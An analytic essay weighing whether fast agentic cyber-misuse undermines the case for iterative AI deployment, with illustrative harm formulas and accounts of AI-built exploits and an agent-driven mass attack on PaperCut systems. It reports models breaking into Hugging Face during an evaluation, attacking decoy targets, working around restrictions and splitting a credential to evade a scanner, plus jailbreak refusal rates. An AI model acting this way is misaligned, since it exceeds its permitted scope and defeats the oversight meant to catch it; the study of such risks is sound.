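# Does agentic misuse undercut the case for iterative AI deployment?

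## The case for releasing AI in steps, and the challenge from agentic misuse

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI models and using what the developer learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended the practice for years, and its rival Anthropic has its own version. The main alternative is to study a system in the laboratory and release it late, to a few people, or not at all. Defenders of iterative deployment argue that, even if early releases do some harm, developers learn things from small early mistakes that they could not learn in a laboratory, and that a developer that skips those mistakes will make its first real ones with a much more powerful system.

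Early coding models completed a few lines at a time. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), models could work alone for hours or even days on a complex task. That helps an engineer with a backlog, and it helps a thief too. If the thief's agent can turn a newly found weakness into a working attack within hours, the developer's lesson may come after most of the damage. Whether the case for iterative deployment survives this depends a good deal on how one states the case. Here it is as five premises, reconstructed mostly from OpenAI's statements:

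1. Testing before release cannot foresee every harm that a model will do or help people do.
2. Real use brings to light harms that the testing missed.
3. Early harms are small and reversible, because early models are weak.
4. Developers fix what they find before much stronger models arrive.
5. Society adapts along the way, so that people, firms and governments meet each new model better prepared.

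Premises 1 and 2 show only that release is informative, which is also true of testing new brakes on a public road. Premise 3 keeps the risk of harm from getting the information low, and premise 4 makes the information useful in time.

### How OpenAI came to the argument

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. It published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). In May the company switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, as MIT Technology Review reported. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

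The pauses left time for research. In August OpenAI wrote that its plan for the largest model could still change if people used the 774-million-parameter model maliciously, or because of a finding by one of four outside research partners. Cornell researchers then had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the largest model. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

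So evidence from one stage did bear on the next, which the argument depends on. But this was an easy case, because the model could do little damage. The finding of no misuse was also weak evidence, since OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. It further conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without any release, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

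The next evidence came from GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and offered through an API, an interface that lets outside programmers use a model without having a copy of it. The company could therefore monitor how people used the model and cut off their access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is probably the best support for premises 1 and 2 in any of these texts. OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, but the hundreds of actors it stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's answers to guard against long disinformation articles. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts might be the greater risk, which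 more thought about long articles would not have revealed.

The same document supports premise 3, but only for the period it covers. Medical spam is a nuisance, and OpenAI could close the account. The document is less reassuring about speed, because OpenAI admitted taking longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI extended the reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right". OpenAI wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and time for people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It also wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment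 if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and the first danger it listed was "empowering malicious actors". OpenAI did not say how much empowerment would be enough to change its plans, so it raised the question of whether misuse undercuts the argument but left it open.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained why the company releases AI in steps. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. Developers who expect a jump can only practice for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. In that case, it argued, developers can apply what they learn from today's model to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".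 It also cautioned that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive, and said it might limit some future systems to trusted users.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the first-named author of the 2022 lessons, disputed the history, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, The Decoder reported. Fortune (2025) reported a larger worry, that the new text tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The five premises cannot settle that dispute, because they support moving in steps but don't support any particular size of step, or putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait.

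*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects that OpenAI left the meaning of "continuous" unclear and that the company's plan rests on unproven assumptions. Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Harm can also rise unevenly while ability improves continuously, if a modest improvement enables a model to break into a system unaided.

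OpenAI's statements from 2026 keep the argument but add more conditions. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* listed iterative deployment among three principles for models with strong hacking skills. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* gave the plainest version yet of premise 1, which is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before certain kinds of frontier training run continue.

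Then on November 30 OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for building smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards suffice before they pass each new threshold of capability. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Even taken at face value, the proposal is a little hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2022, when developers were to learn from use and then add safeguards. If the safeguards have to come first, developers must rely on testing to show that they suffice, and by premise 1 testing alone cannot show that.

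### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also argues that safety research needs constant contact with reality, but mostly through training and evaluating models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety-minded company needs such models to study. This argument supports building them but doesn't require the public to use them. Anthropic kept its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, for safety research. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and said it remained concerned that its own research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

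By 2026 the two companies sounded more alike. Anthropic's plan that April for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release, was to test and refine new safeguards on a less risky model first, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This is iterative deployment with the stages ordered by risk, and it works to the extent that lessons from the weaker model apply to the stronger one.

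### Misuse by people, misbehaviour by models

Agentic misuse is deliberate harmful use of an AI system that carries out many steps of a task itself, with little human direction. A fraudster who has a chatbot draft one phishing email is misusing it, but the misuse is not agentic because the fraudster does the rest of the work. An agent that breaks into a computer when nobody asked it to is not being misused, because no person intended the harm. This is usually called misalignment.

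OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, treats malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model as separate dangers. The second danger had materialized earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI measures the two dangers with different tests. When testers used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted decoy targets around a very hard task to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. That test involved no malicious user, so it doesn't measure the danger from misuse. In the jailbreak test,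 Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which OpenAI's other layers of defence would have to catch.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. OpenAI's July restatement of iterative deployment draws on a case in which employees using a model internally saw it work around its restrictions, and the company paused it. This is a good example of use revealing what tests had missed. But those employees wanted the model to behave, and OpenAI controlled the setting. Strangers who hide what they are doing and change their methods after each fix are a harder test of iterative deployment.

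### Flaws in software and holes in safeguards

Discussions of fast attacks often fail to distinguish two kinds of weakness. The first is a flaw in ordinary software, such as a browser or an operating system, that lets an intruder do something the software's maker never intended. An exploit is a working method for using such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a patch for it. An N-day is a flaw that is public and patched, but still open on every system whose owner has not installed the patch. The patch gap is the period in which a patch is public but many systems still lack it. Time-to-exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. The starting point varies between sources, so their figures are often not comparable.

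OpenAI's tests of Astra involved both kinds of flaw. The company gave the model 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how often it could build working exploits for them. During the tests, the model also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

The other kind of weakness lies in the AI model's own protections. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. OpenAI explains in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that when someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, mitigates it and tests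 again. Correction time runs from the first misuse of a weakness until a fix is working, and it consists of detection, diagnosis, repair and rollout.

Developers also have blunter tools. A rollback withdraws a released model or restores an earlier version, by the company's choice or on a government's order. Staged access gives a model, or its riskier abilities, to selected users before or instead of the public. Neither helps much once a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it, because its maker cannot withdraw the copies. The pauses between GPT-2's release stages mattered because the model ended up open-weight and OpenAI had no other way to slow or stop its spread.

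An attacker may well use both kinds of weakness in one operation, by jailbreaking a model and then using it to exploit N-days. Different parties then have to fix the two weaknesses. The AI company can fix the jailbreak on its own servers, but a hospital that hasn't installed last month's patch is still vulnerable.

### Which premises the challenge reaches

Fast, autonomous exploitation does not weaken premise 1 and may strengthen it, because a system that can take thousands of steps in an unfamiliar network can surprise its testers in more ways than one that only answers questions.

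Premise 2 is right that a real attack is informative to anyone who sees it, but it also makes the doubtful assumption that the developer will see it, and soon. An agent can divide an attack into steps that each look innocent. In one of the cases OpenAI described in July, a model split an access credential into two fragments so that a scanner would not recognise it. That model was acting on its own, but a human attacker could have an agent do the same. When a model is open-weight, the developer cannot see how it is used at all.

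Agentic misuse most directly challenges premise 3. The misuse OpenAI encountered in 2022 was minor. Astra was its first model to reach a Critical level of hacking ability, whose definition includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's broad release, describes much stronger protections against such use. If those protections fail, though, one user can do at scale what once took a skilled team, and the theft of a database can't be undone. Even an early model that is weak compared with its successors may be strong enough to do this kind of damage.

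Premise 4 concerns whether companies can fix problems before the next, stronger model arrives. They now have less time to do so. OpenAI deployed its first model rated High for hacking ability in February 2026 and its first rated Critical in September. But even a company that closes each jailbreak in days, while new models take months, could be too late to stop an attacker who needs only hours. Because of agentic misuse, the argument needs a further premise, that fixes usually come before attackers do serious damage with the current model. Without it, the argument can fail even if premise 4 is true.

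Premise 5 is the one that agents both weaken and support. Institutions that take weeks to install a patch are poorly protected against attacks that take hours, and OpenAI has itself argued that the world should be able to slow frontier development so that societal resilience can keep pace. But defenders can use the same agents. In an interview reported by Aletihad (2026), Altman justified releasing Astra by saying that society can defend itself against a coming change in cyberattacks only by using tools like it. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and warned that this advantage may narrow. In 2023, adaptation meant having time to understand and regulate AI, but in this newer argument it means patching flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, which is much harder to promise.

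If developers cannot see the misuse, or cannot repair a weakness before attackers move to another, the feedback loop stops working. If only premise 3 fails, the loop still works and developers learn as much as before, but there is more harm, most of it to people who never chose to take part.

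## When learning from mistakes can keep up with the harm

To tell whether a feedback loop has stopped working or still works but allows more harm, we have to compare the harm attackers do before a fix with the harm the fix prevents afterwards. Some simple arithmetic, using only illustrative numbers, helps with this comparison.

### Correction time and the harm before a fix

The correction time, L, is the sum of the time spent on detection, diagnosis, repair and rollout. Detection lasts from the first misuse until somebody who can act on it notices. Diagnosis means finding out which weakness the attacker used. Repair means building and testing a fix, and rollout means getting it onto every system that needs it. A day saved in detection shortens L as much as a day saved in repair. But if detection takes seven days out of ten and the other parts take one day each, halving repair time saves half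 a day, while halving detection time saves three and a half.

Now let h(t) be the harm rate, meaning the harm attackers do per day at time t after the first misuse. The harm before the fix, H, is the harm rate added up over the whole correction time:

H = ∫ h(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = L

If the rate is constant, this is hL. With one victim a day and a correction time of 10 days, there are 10 victims. Suppose agents then let the same attackers reach 10 victims a day. If the company still takes 10 days to correct the problem, there are 100 victims, and it would have to cut its correction time to one day to get back to 10.

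The rate may also grow, for instance because attackers copy a method that works. If it starts at h₀ and grows at a steady rate g, the harm before the fix is

H = h₀(e^(gL) − 1)/g

If the harm starts at h₀ = 1 victim a day and grows at g = 0.1 a day, the harm rate doubles about once a week. About 17 people are harmed in the first 10 days and 191 in the first 30, so a correction that takes three times as long leads to about eleven times as many victims. Most of the harm comes late, since attackers are reaching about 20 people a day by day 30. This is a reason to ship a crude fix early. If a company cuts the harm rate to a tenth of what it would have been on day 10, and closes the weakness completely on day 30, there are about 35 victims instead of 191.

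Both formulas are simplifications. They assume exponential growth, which can only describe the early part of an outbreak because attackers run out of easy targets. They also assume that a fix starts working everywhere at once, which is roughly right for a jailbreak fix but quite wrong for a software patch.

### Fast attacks and repeated attacks

A fix that takes days will usually come too late to stop an attack that takes hours, but it can still prevent later attacks. Suppose that one attack starts each day for 100 days, that each takes two days, and that the correction time is 10 days. When the fix arrives, nine attacks have finished and a tenth is halfway through, but the fix prevents about 90 more.

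The speed of each attack matters less here than one might expect. If each attack took 20 days, the fix would arrive before any had finished, and the company might save everyone. With two-day attacks, nine finish before the fix, and with two-hour attacks, ten do. Going from two days to two hours therefore adds one victim in 100, provided that attackers still start only one attack a day. But an agent that finishes in two hours can attack someone else the same day. If greater speed means ten attacks a day, about 100 will finish before the fix. Measured exploit times show how fast attackers move, but the number of attacks they start is at least as important.

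Failure across attacks is more serious and can happen in several ways. If half the attackers switch to another model once the fix arrives, the fix prevents 45 attacks instead of 90. If the attackers expect the fix and start all 100 attacks in the first ten days, it prevents none. If nobody detects the misuse, there is no fix. Attackers may also find a new jailbreak after each fix. If finding each one takes ten days and the company takes another ten to close it, the model is open to them half the time and about 50 of the 100 attacks succeed.

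### When release pays

The 90 attacks that the fix prevented justify repairing the model but not releasing it, because without the release nobody could have used it for any of the 100. Release is worthwhile as a way of learning only if the lesson prevents harm that would have happened even without the release, such as harm from the developer's next model or from a rival's model with the same weakness.

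Let P be the later harm of this kind that the lesson prevents, and let U be the damage that continues after the fix because nobody can undo it, such as the circulation of stolen medical records. Release is worthwhile only if P is greater than H + U. It also has to do better than learning the same lesson without a release.

Suppose a company's next model would let attackers reach ten victims a day for ten days, or 100 in all, through a weakness that the current model shares. If the company releases the current model first, attackers reach 10 victims, and the company learns about the weakness in time. If it runs closed tests instead, it avoids those early victims, but the tests find the weakness only with probability p, so the company should expect 100(1 − p) victims later. Early release does less harm as long as p is below 0.9. If irreversible damage from early release adds the equivalent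 of 20 more victims, p has to be below 0.7. If the lesson has only a 50% chance of carrying over to the stronger model, early release leads to 10 victims now and an expected 50 later, so p has to be below 0.4 even without the irreversible damage.

This leaves out the model's other benefits, which may be large. But it shows that the disagreement should be about whether tests miss most weaknesses and whether lessons carry over well from one model to the next. Someone who believes both should favour early release even if attackers are fast, while someone who doubts either should be much more hesitant.

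*The Guardians Can't Keep Up*, a newsletter essay about AI agents, argues for hesitating, using the idea of option value from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. When a decision is hard to reverse, waiting for more information has value, so one should be surer before committing. This reasoning is right, but it applies only if information arrives during the wait. If some harms come to light only in use, a developer that waits learns nothing about them unless its tests improve or it can learn from a rival's mistakes. Even without new information, waiting may be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to patch their systems.

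### Trial and error against anticipation

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) made a general case for learning from mistakes in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* responding to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error, and thought the steam engine would never have survived under that rule. The first versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and they get safer as people find the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. People also cannot guard against everything in advance, because the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred.

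Wildavsky called preventing harm "anticipation" and the ability to recover from it "resilience". He wanted a balance between them, with people guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they come. In *Searching for Safety*, he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually the better strategy.

The American Enterprise Institute (2024), a think tank, used Wildavsky's book to criticise SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It objected to the bill's assumption that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. If this criticism is sound, it also applies to any company committee that would judge, under OpenAI's November proposal, whether safeguards are sufficient.

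Agentic misuse challenges Wildavsky's claim that pioneers pay the costs of premature development. That arrangement is fair enough when an engine bursts in its owner's workshop, but when someone uses an agent to rob a hospital, the harm falls on patients who never used the model. Wildavsky thought the real question was who would bear which risks, but his argument does not make it fair for strangers to bear them.

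Wildavsky himself named the other difficulty, which is that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. The formulas above treat correction time as fixed, but it may well lengthen as attacks multiply, in which case more attacks would both raise the harm rate and slow the fix. If a security team can diagnose two incidents a day and ten arrive each day, then after ten days it has a backlog of 80 cases, or 40 days of work.

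Wildavsky also accepted that some situations call for anticipation. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole society and cause a catastrophe, that society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

### Errors that leave no chance to learn

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work for these risks because nobody can learn from the error. In the terms used above, P is zero, since there are no later attacks for the lesson to prevent.

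Bostrom's argument is hard to dispute, but it covers very little of the agentic misuse that people have seen so far. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Theft from a company is a local risk, however bad it is for the company. He even counted the world wars among the disasters that humanity has learned to manage by trial and error. His argument therefore implies that a developer must not rely on iterative deployment where humanity might not recover from the first serious misuse.

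The limit on acceptable harm should probably be well short of extinction. A commentary published by IEET, a technology think tank, argues that a disaster that kills a substantial portion of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. Survivors could learn from such a disaster, but no plausible lesson would justify so many deaths.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that small disasters teach people about large ones. Bostrom conceded this for some risks in a footnote, noting that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of a large one. He added that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. The reply therefore depends on whether misuse of today's models shows what misuse of stronger ones would be like. Scientists can extrapolate from small meteors because meteors of all sizes obey the same physics. A company that has only seen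 people misuse a model while directing it closely may not learn much about what happens when an attacker leaves a stronger one to work alone for a week.

### Control that comes too late

Even when people can recover from a mistake, they may understand it too late to correct it easily. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

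Iterative deployment looks like a way out, because a developer that releases weak models early can learn while change is still easy. Collingridge proposed a similar solution, which was to make decisions that are "corrigible", or easy to correct. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage that they can soon put right. These conditions are close to a short correction time, a low harm rate and little irreversible damage. By this standard, releasing GPT-3 through an API was fairly corrigible, but releasing the full GPT-2 with open weights was not.

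Collingridge also saw why decisions become harder to correct. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists competition, dogmatic experts and large, capital-intensive projects among the causes. All of these are familiar in AI. A company can switch off a model on its own servers immediately, but doing so becomes expensive once customers have built their businesses on it and a rival is ready to serve them.

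Croy objected that corrigibility costs money, and that in a technology's early days nobody can tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, and no developer can spend everything on finding errors. Deciding how much to spend requires some prediction of how bad the errors will be, which Collingridge thought impossible. Croy answered that ignorance comes in degrees, since it was much easier to predict the effects of the electric car in 1990 than those of the car in 1908. Agentic misuse probably falls between these two cases. Companies have long experience of data theft and can estimate what it costs, but they have little experience of attackers who can run hundreds of skilled agents at once.

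The historical record is better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson points out that regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and later cleaned them up. He finds that control tends to succeed when a technology is new but does harm in a familiar way. It has also succeeded in civil aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations build precautions into their equipment and routines. Control is harder when the risk depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when the technology is loosely defined, as he says AI is.

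AI hacking has features of both the easy and the hard cases. The software flaws are often of familiar kinds, but the harm depends on what users decide to do. A model on one company's servers is a little like an airline, because someone is in charge and can change the procedures. An open-weight model is more like the $200 gene-editing kits that worry Parson, who sees little choice with them except to intervene early or hope for the best. He also warns that catching up late counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Misuse is also harder to control than smog because attackers change their methods to get past safeguards.

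### Problems that stay hidden

All of this assumes that somebody eventually sees the problem, an assumption the AI safety researcher John Wentworth questioned in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argued that humanity probably survives advanced AI if people can see its faults and fix them one by one, so those who want to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on cases where that isn't possible. One such case is a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in ability after which people have to get the first system right on the first try. Another is an AI that behaves well to deceive its makers.

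Wentworth was more interested in plainer failures. If an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they may make the software fail silently, so that the executive's dashboard looks healthy while customers see the same faults. He thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect, because it also rewards faults that the raters overlook. Companies that fight misuse face a similar problem. If a company bans every attacker its monitors catch, the attackers who remain are the ones its monitors miss, so a fall in detected cases may mean either less misuse or better-hidden misuse.

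His example closest to misuse is a cheap fusion generator that somebody designs with an AI model. It works perfectly, and the plans spread before people discover that it is easy to turn into a bomb. No test revealed the danger because nobody had thought to check for it. Feedback can also be too slow, as it was with leaded petrol, whose harms became apparent only after decades of widespread use.

Wentworth considered the objection that this proves too much, since organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He replied that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century capabilities. That is a reasonable answer about extinction, but much of the objection still holds for lesser harms. People often discover hidden problems through a disaster, and those who survive can fix the cause, although learning about it this way does far more harm than necessary.

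Misuse is also easier to see than some of the failures Wentworth had in mind. A victim is unlikely to miss a ransom demand, even without knowing which model the attacker used. Developers can also search for hidden problems by planting decoys, as OpenAI did in its tests of Astra. More generally, even if developers must get one critical attempt right, they can still learn from earlier attempts. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers this possibility for AI systems that accept correction, and asks whether careful iteration could make a roughly controllable AI fully controllable. Even this more hopeful essay says that an attempt to build a superintelligence of that kind would probably fail.

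A fast takeoff is the extreme case of a harm rate that grows faster than people can respond, but milder growth can also defeat a slow correction. If M is the most harm that a society will accept before a fix, the growth formula gives the longest correction time it can afford:

L = ln(1 + gM/h₀)/g

With the earlier illustrative values of one victim a day at the start and a growth rate of 0.1 a day, a society that will accept at most 191 victims reaches that limit in 30 days. If the growth rate doubles, it reaches the limit in only about 18 days. At the original growth rate, accepting ten times as many victims would gain it about 23 days.

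## How fast attackers exploit software flaws

The security firm Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting software flaws, on average, a week before the patch came out, a mean time-to-exploit of −7 days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This figure measures something narrower than it seems to, as do most other figures quoted about the speed of attacks. Taken at face value, it would make any plan to learn from attacks and fix things in time sound hopeless.

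### How the average can fall below zero

The clock for time-to-exploit starts at a flaw's patch or disclosure, so an attack with a zero-day counts as a negative number of days.

Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, two of them 60 and 10 days before the patch and the other three 2, 8 and 25 days after it. The mean time from patch to exploitation is −7 days, even though attackers exploited most of the flaws after the patch. The median is 2 days. Excluding the two flaws exploited before the patch (zero-days) raises the mean to about 12 days.

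The mean time-to-exploit can also fall without anybody writing exploits faster. Suppose attackers always exploit a patched flaw 20 days after the patch and always start using a zero-day 40 days before its patch. If the share of flaws that are zero-days rises from 25% to 45%, the mean falls from 5 days to −7. Better investigation can lower the mean too. If investigators discover that spies started using a flaw 100 days before the patch, rather than 60 as previously thought, the time-to-exploit for that flaw falls by 40 days, even though the discovery only shows that victims took longer to notice the attacks.

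Mandiant's earlier figures were 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. The figures are comparable only if Mandiant treated zero-days the same way every year. Kutscher gives neither the rule for counting zero-days nor their share in the latest estimate, and without them nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from faster attacks on patched flaws. Those attacks can't explain all of it, because an attack on a patched flaw never counts as less than zero days. Faster attacks on patched flaws could bring the mean down only to zero, so any fall below that must come from zero-days.

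Kutscher links the estimate to espionage groups that break into routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, where victims have few tools for spotting an intruder. Mandiant did not think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI, and it attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Exploiting a software flaw was the most common way in, but it accounted for only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated.

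Mandiant's investigators also found a speedup that can be explained without AI. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. In 2025, the median was 22 seconds, largely because the first group had started installing the second group's software during the break-in.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

An experiment can separate the effect of AI from other changes more easily than field data can. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a patch into a working exploit. A patch gives attackers a good hint about the flaw it repairs, but working out how to exploit that flaw used to take an expert weeks, which gave users time to install the patch. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released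 the relevant patch. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days, which are flaws that already have a patch.

The first test used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model worked without internet access. It received the changed code, a severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but not the confidential bug report. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to show that it had found the flaw the patch fixed. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file that should have been inaccessible. Each model had three tries at each step.

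Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from general release, triggered the crash for 14 of the 18 patches and built working exploits for eight. The fastest exploit took just under an hour and the slowest roughly 12 hours. The researchers recorded the fastest successful attempt for each flaw, so an attacker could get all eight exploits in 12 hours only by running all the attempts in parallel. A single agent working through the flaws in order would need longer.

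The measured time to exploit also depends on when the count starts. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, publishes the code of a fix before it releases the new version of the browser, and the median wait for these patches was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had the first exploit within an hour of the fix becoming public, when the new version was still 18 days away. For an attack that day, an analyst counting from the release of the new version would record −18 days, while one counting from the publication of the code would record an hour. Even careful users could have done nothing about such an attack, because they had no update to install.

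The second test was harder, because Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows. It used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all from early 2026 and too recent to be in the models' training data. An exploit counted as successful if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 18 of the flaws within six hours. It also built eight complete exploits for $15,700 in usage fees, about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers can do, so they may now lead users to underestimate the risk.

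Anthropic's public models did much worse, but mainly at the last step. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of them:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 patches: crashes | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox, 18 patches: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows, 21 patches: crashes | 15 | 18 |
| Windows, 21 patches: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

Two older public models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each built one Firefox exploit. Mythos Preview was also more reliable than Opus 4.8. In 50 tries at each Firefox crash, it succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

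The difference between the table's columns is perhaps more important to the case for iterative deployment than the last column itself. It suggests that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was keeping most of this ability from the public by withholding one model. That may not have worked for long, because the public models were improving quickly. Opus 4.5 had produced crashes for only two of the Firefox patches, while Opus 4.8 produced them for 11.

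The experiment leaves out much of what a real attacker has to do. Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models, which a customer would have had to get past. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, whereas attacking the full browser would normally require chaining several exploits. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account or a foothold on the machine. The researchers also did not test finding victims, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection, all of which take time and money.

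Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because Mythos Preview exploited eight of 21 Windows flaws for $15,700, and experts set up the test and checked the results. Even so, if the hardest step in an attack now takes hours of computing instead of weeks of expert work, users have lost most of the protection that this difficulty gave them.

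### A real attack, hour by hour

In August 2026 someone did roughly what Anthropic's researchers had done in the laboratory, but in the real world. On August 27 the maker of PaperCut, a print-management program, published an advisory about two flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attackers through a network of sensors, later reconstructed what happened next.

At 14:44 UTC on August 31, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the advisory along with the vulnerable and patched versions of PaperCut. AI agents then developed exploits and tested them in a practice network. At 18:39, just under four hours after the download, the agents broke into a real victim's network in Australia, and by 21:00 they controlled all of it. The mass attack began at 08:30 the next morning and reached 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September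 2, the agents had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify.

The time-to-exploit here depends on the starting point and on which attack is counted. The mass attack came four hours after the attacker's first download and four days after the advisory. But Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers had already used the same flaws as zero-days in late August, which makes the time negative. A database that records only the first known attack on each flaw would contain the negative number and omit the mass attack. Yet the attacker reached nearly all of the mass attack's victims five or six days after the advisory, when they could have protected themselves by updating.

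AI agents also did not account for most of the delay. For four days, GreyNoise could not connect any of this attacker's activity to the flaws. Riley reports that security researchers, by contrast, used AI models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure.

The agents were better at getting into many networks than at getting far inside them. They gained full control at only 12 of the organisations, taking between five minutes and about two and a half hours each time. GreyNoise attributes the longer delays elsewhere to the attacker not following up. A commercial firewall stopped the attack in at least one case. The agents also broke into organisations in some of the 28 countries the attacker had tried to exclude.

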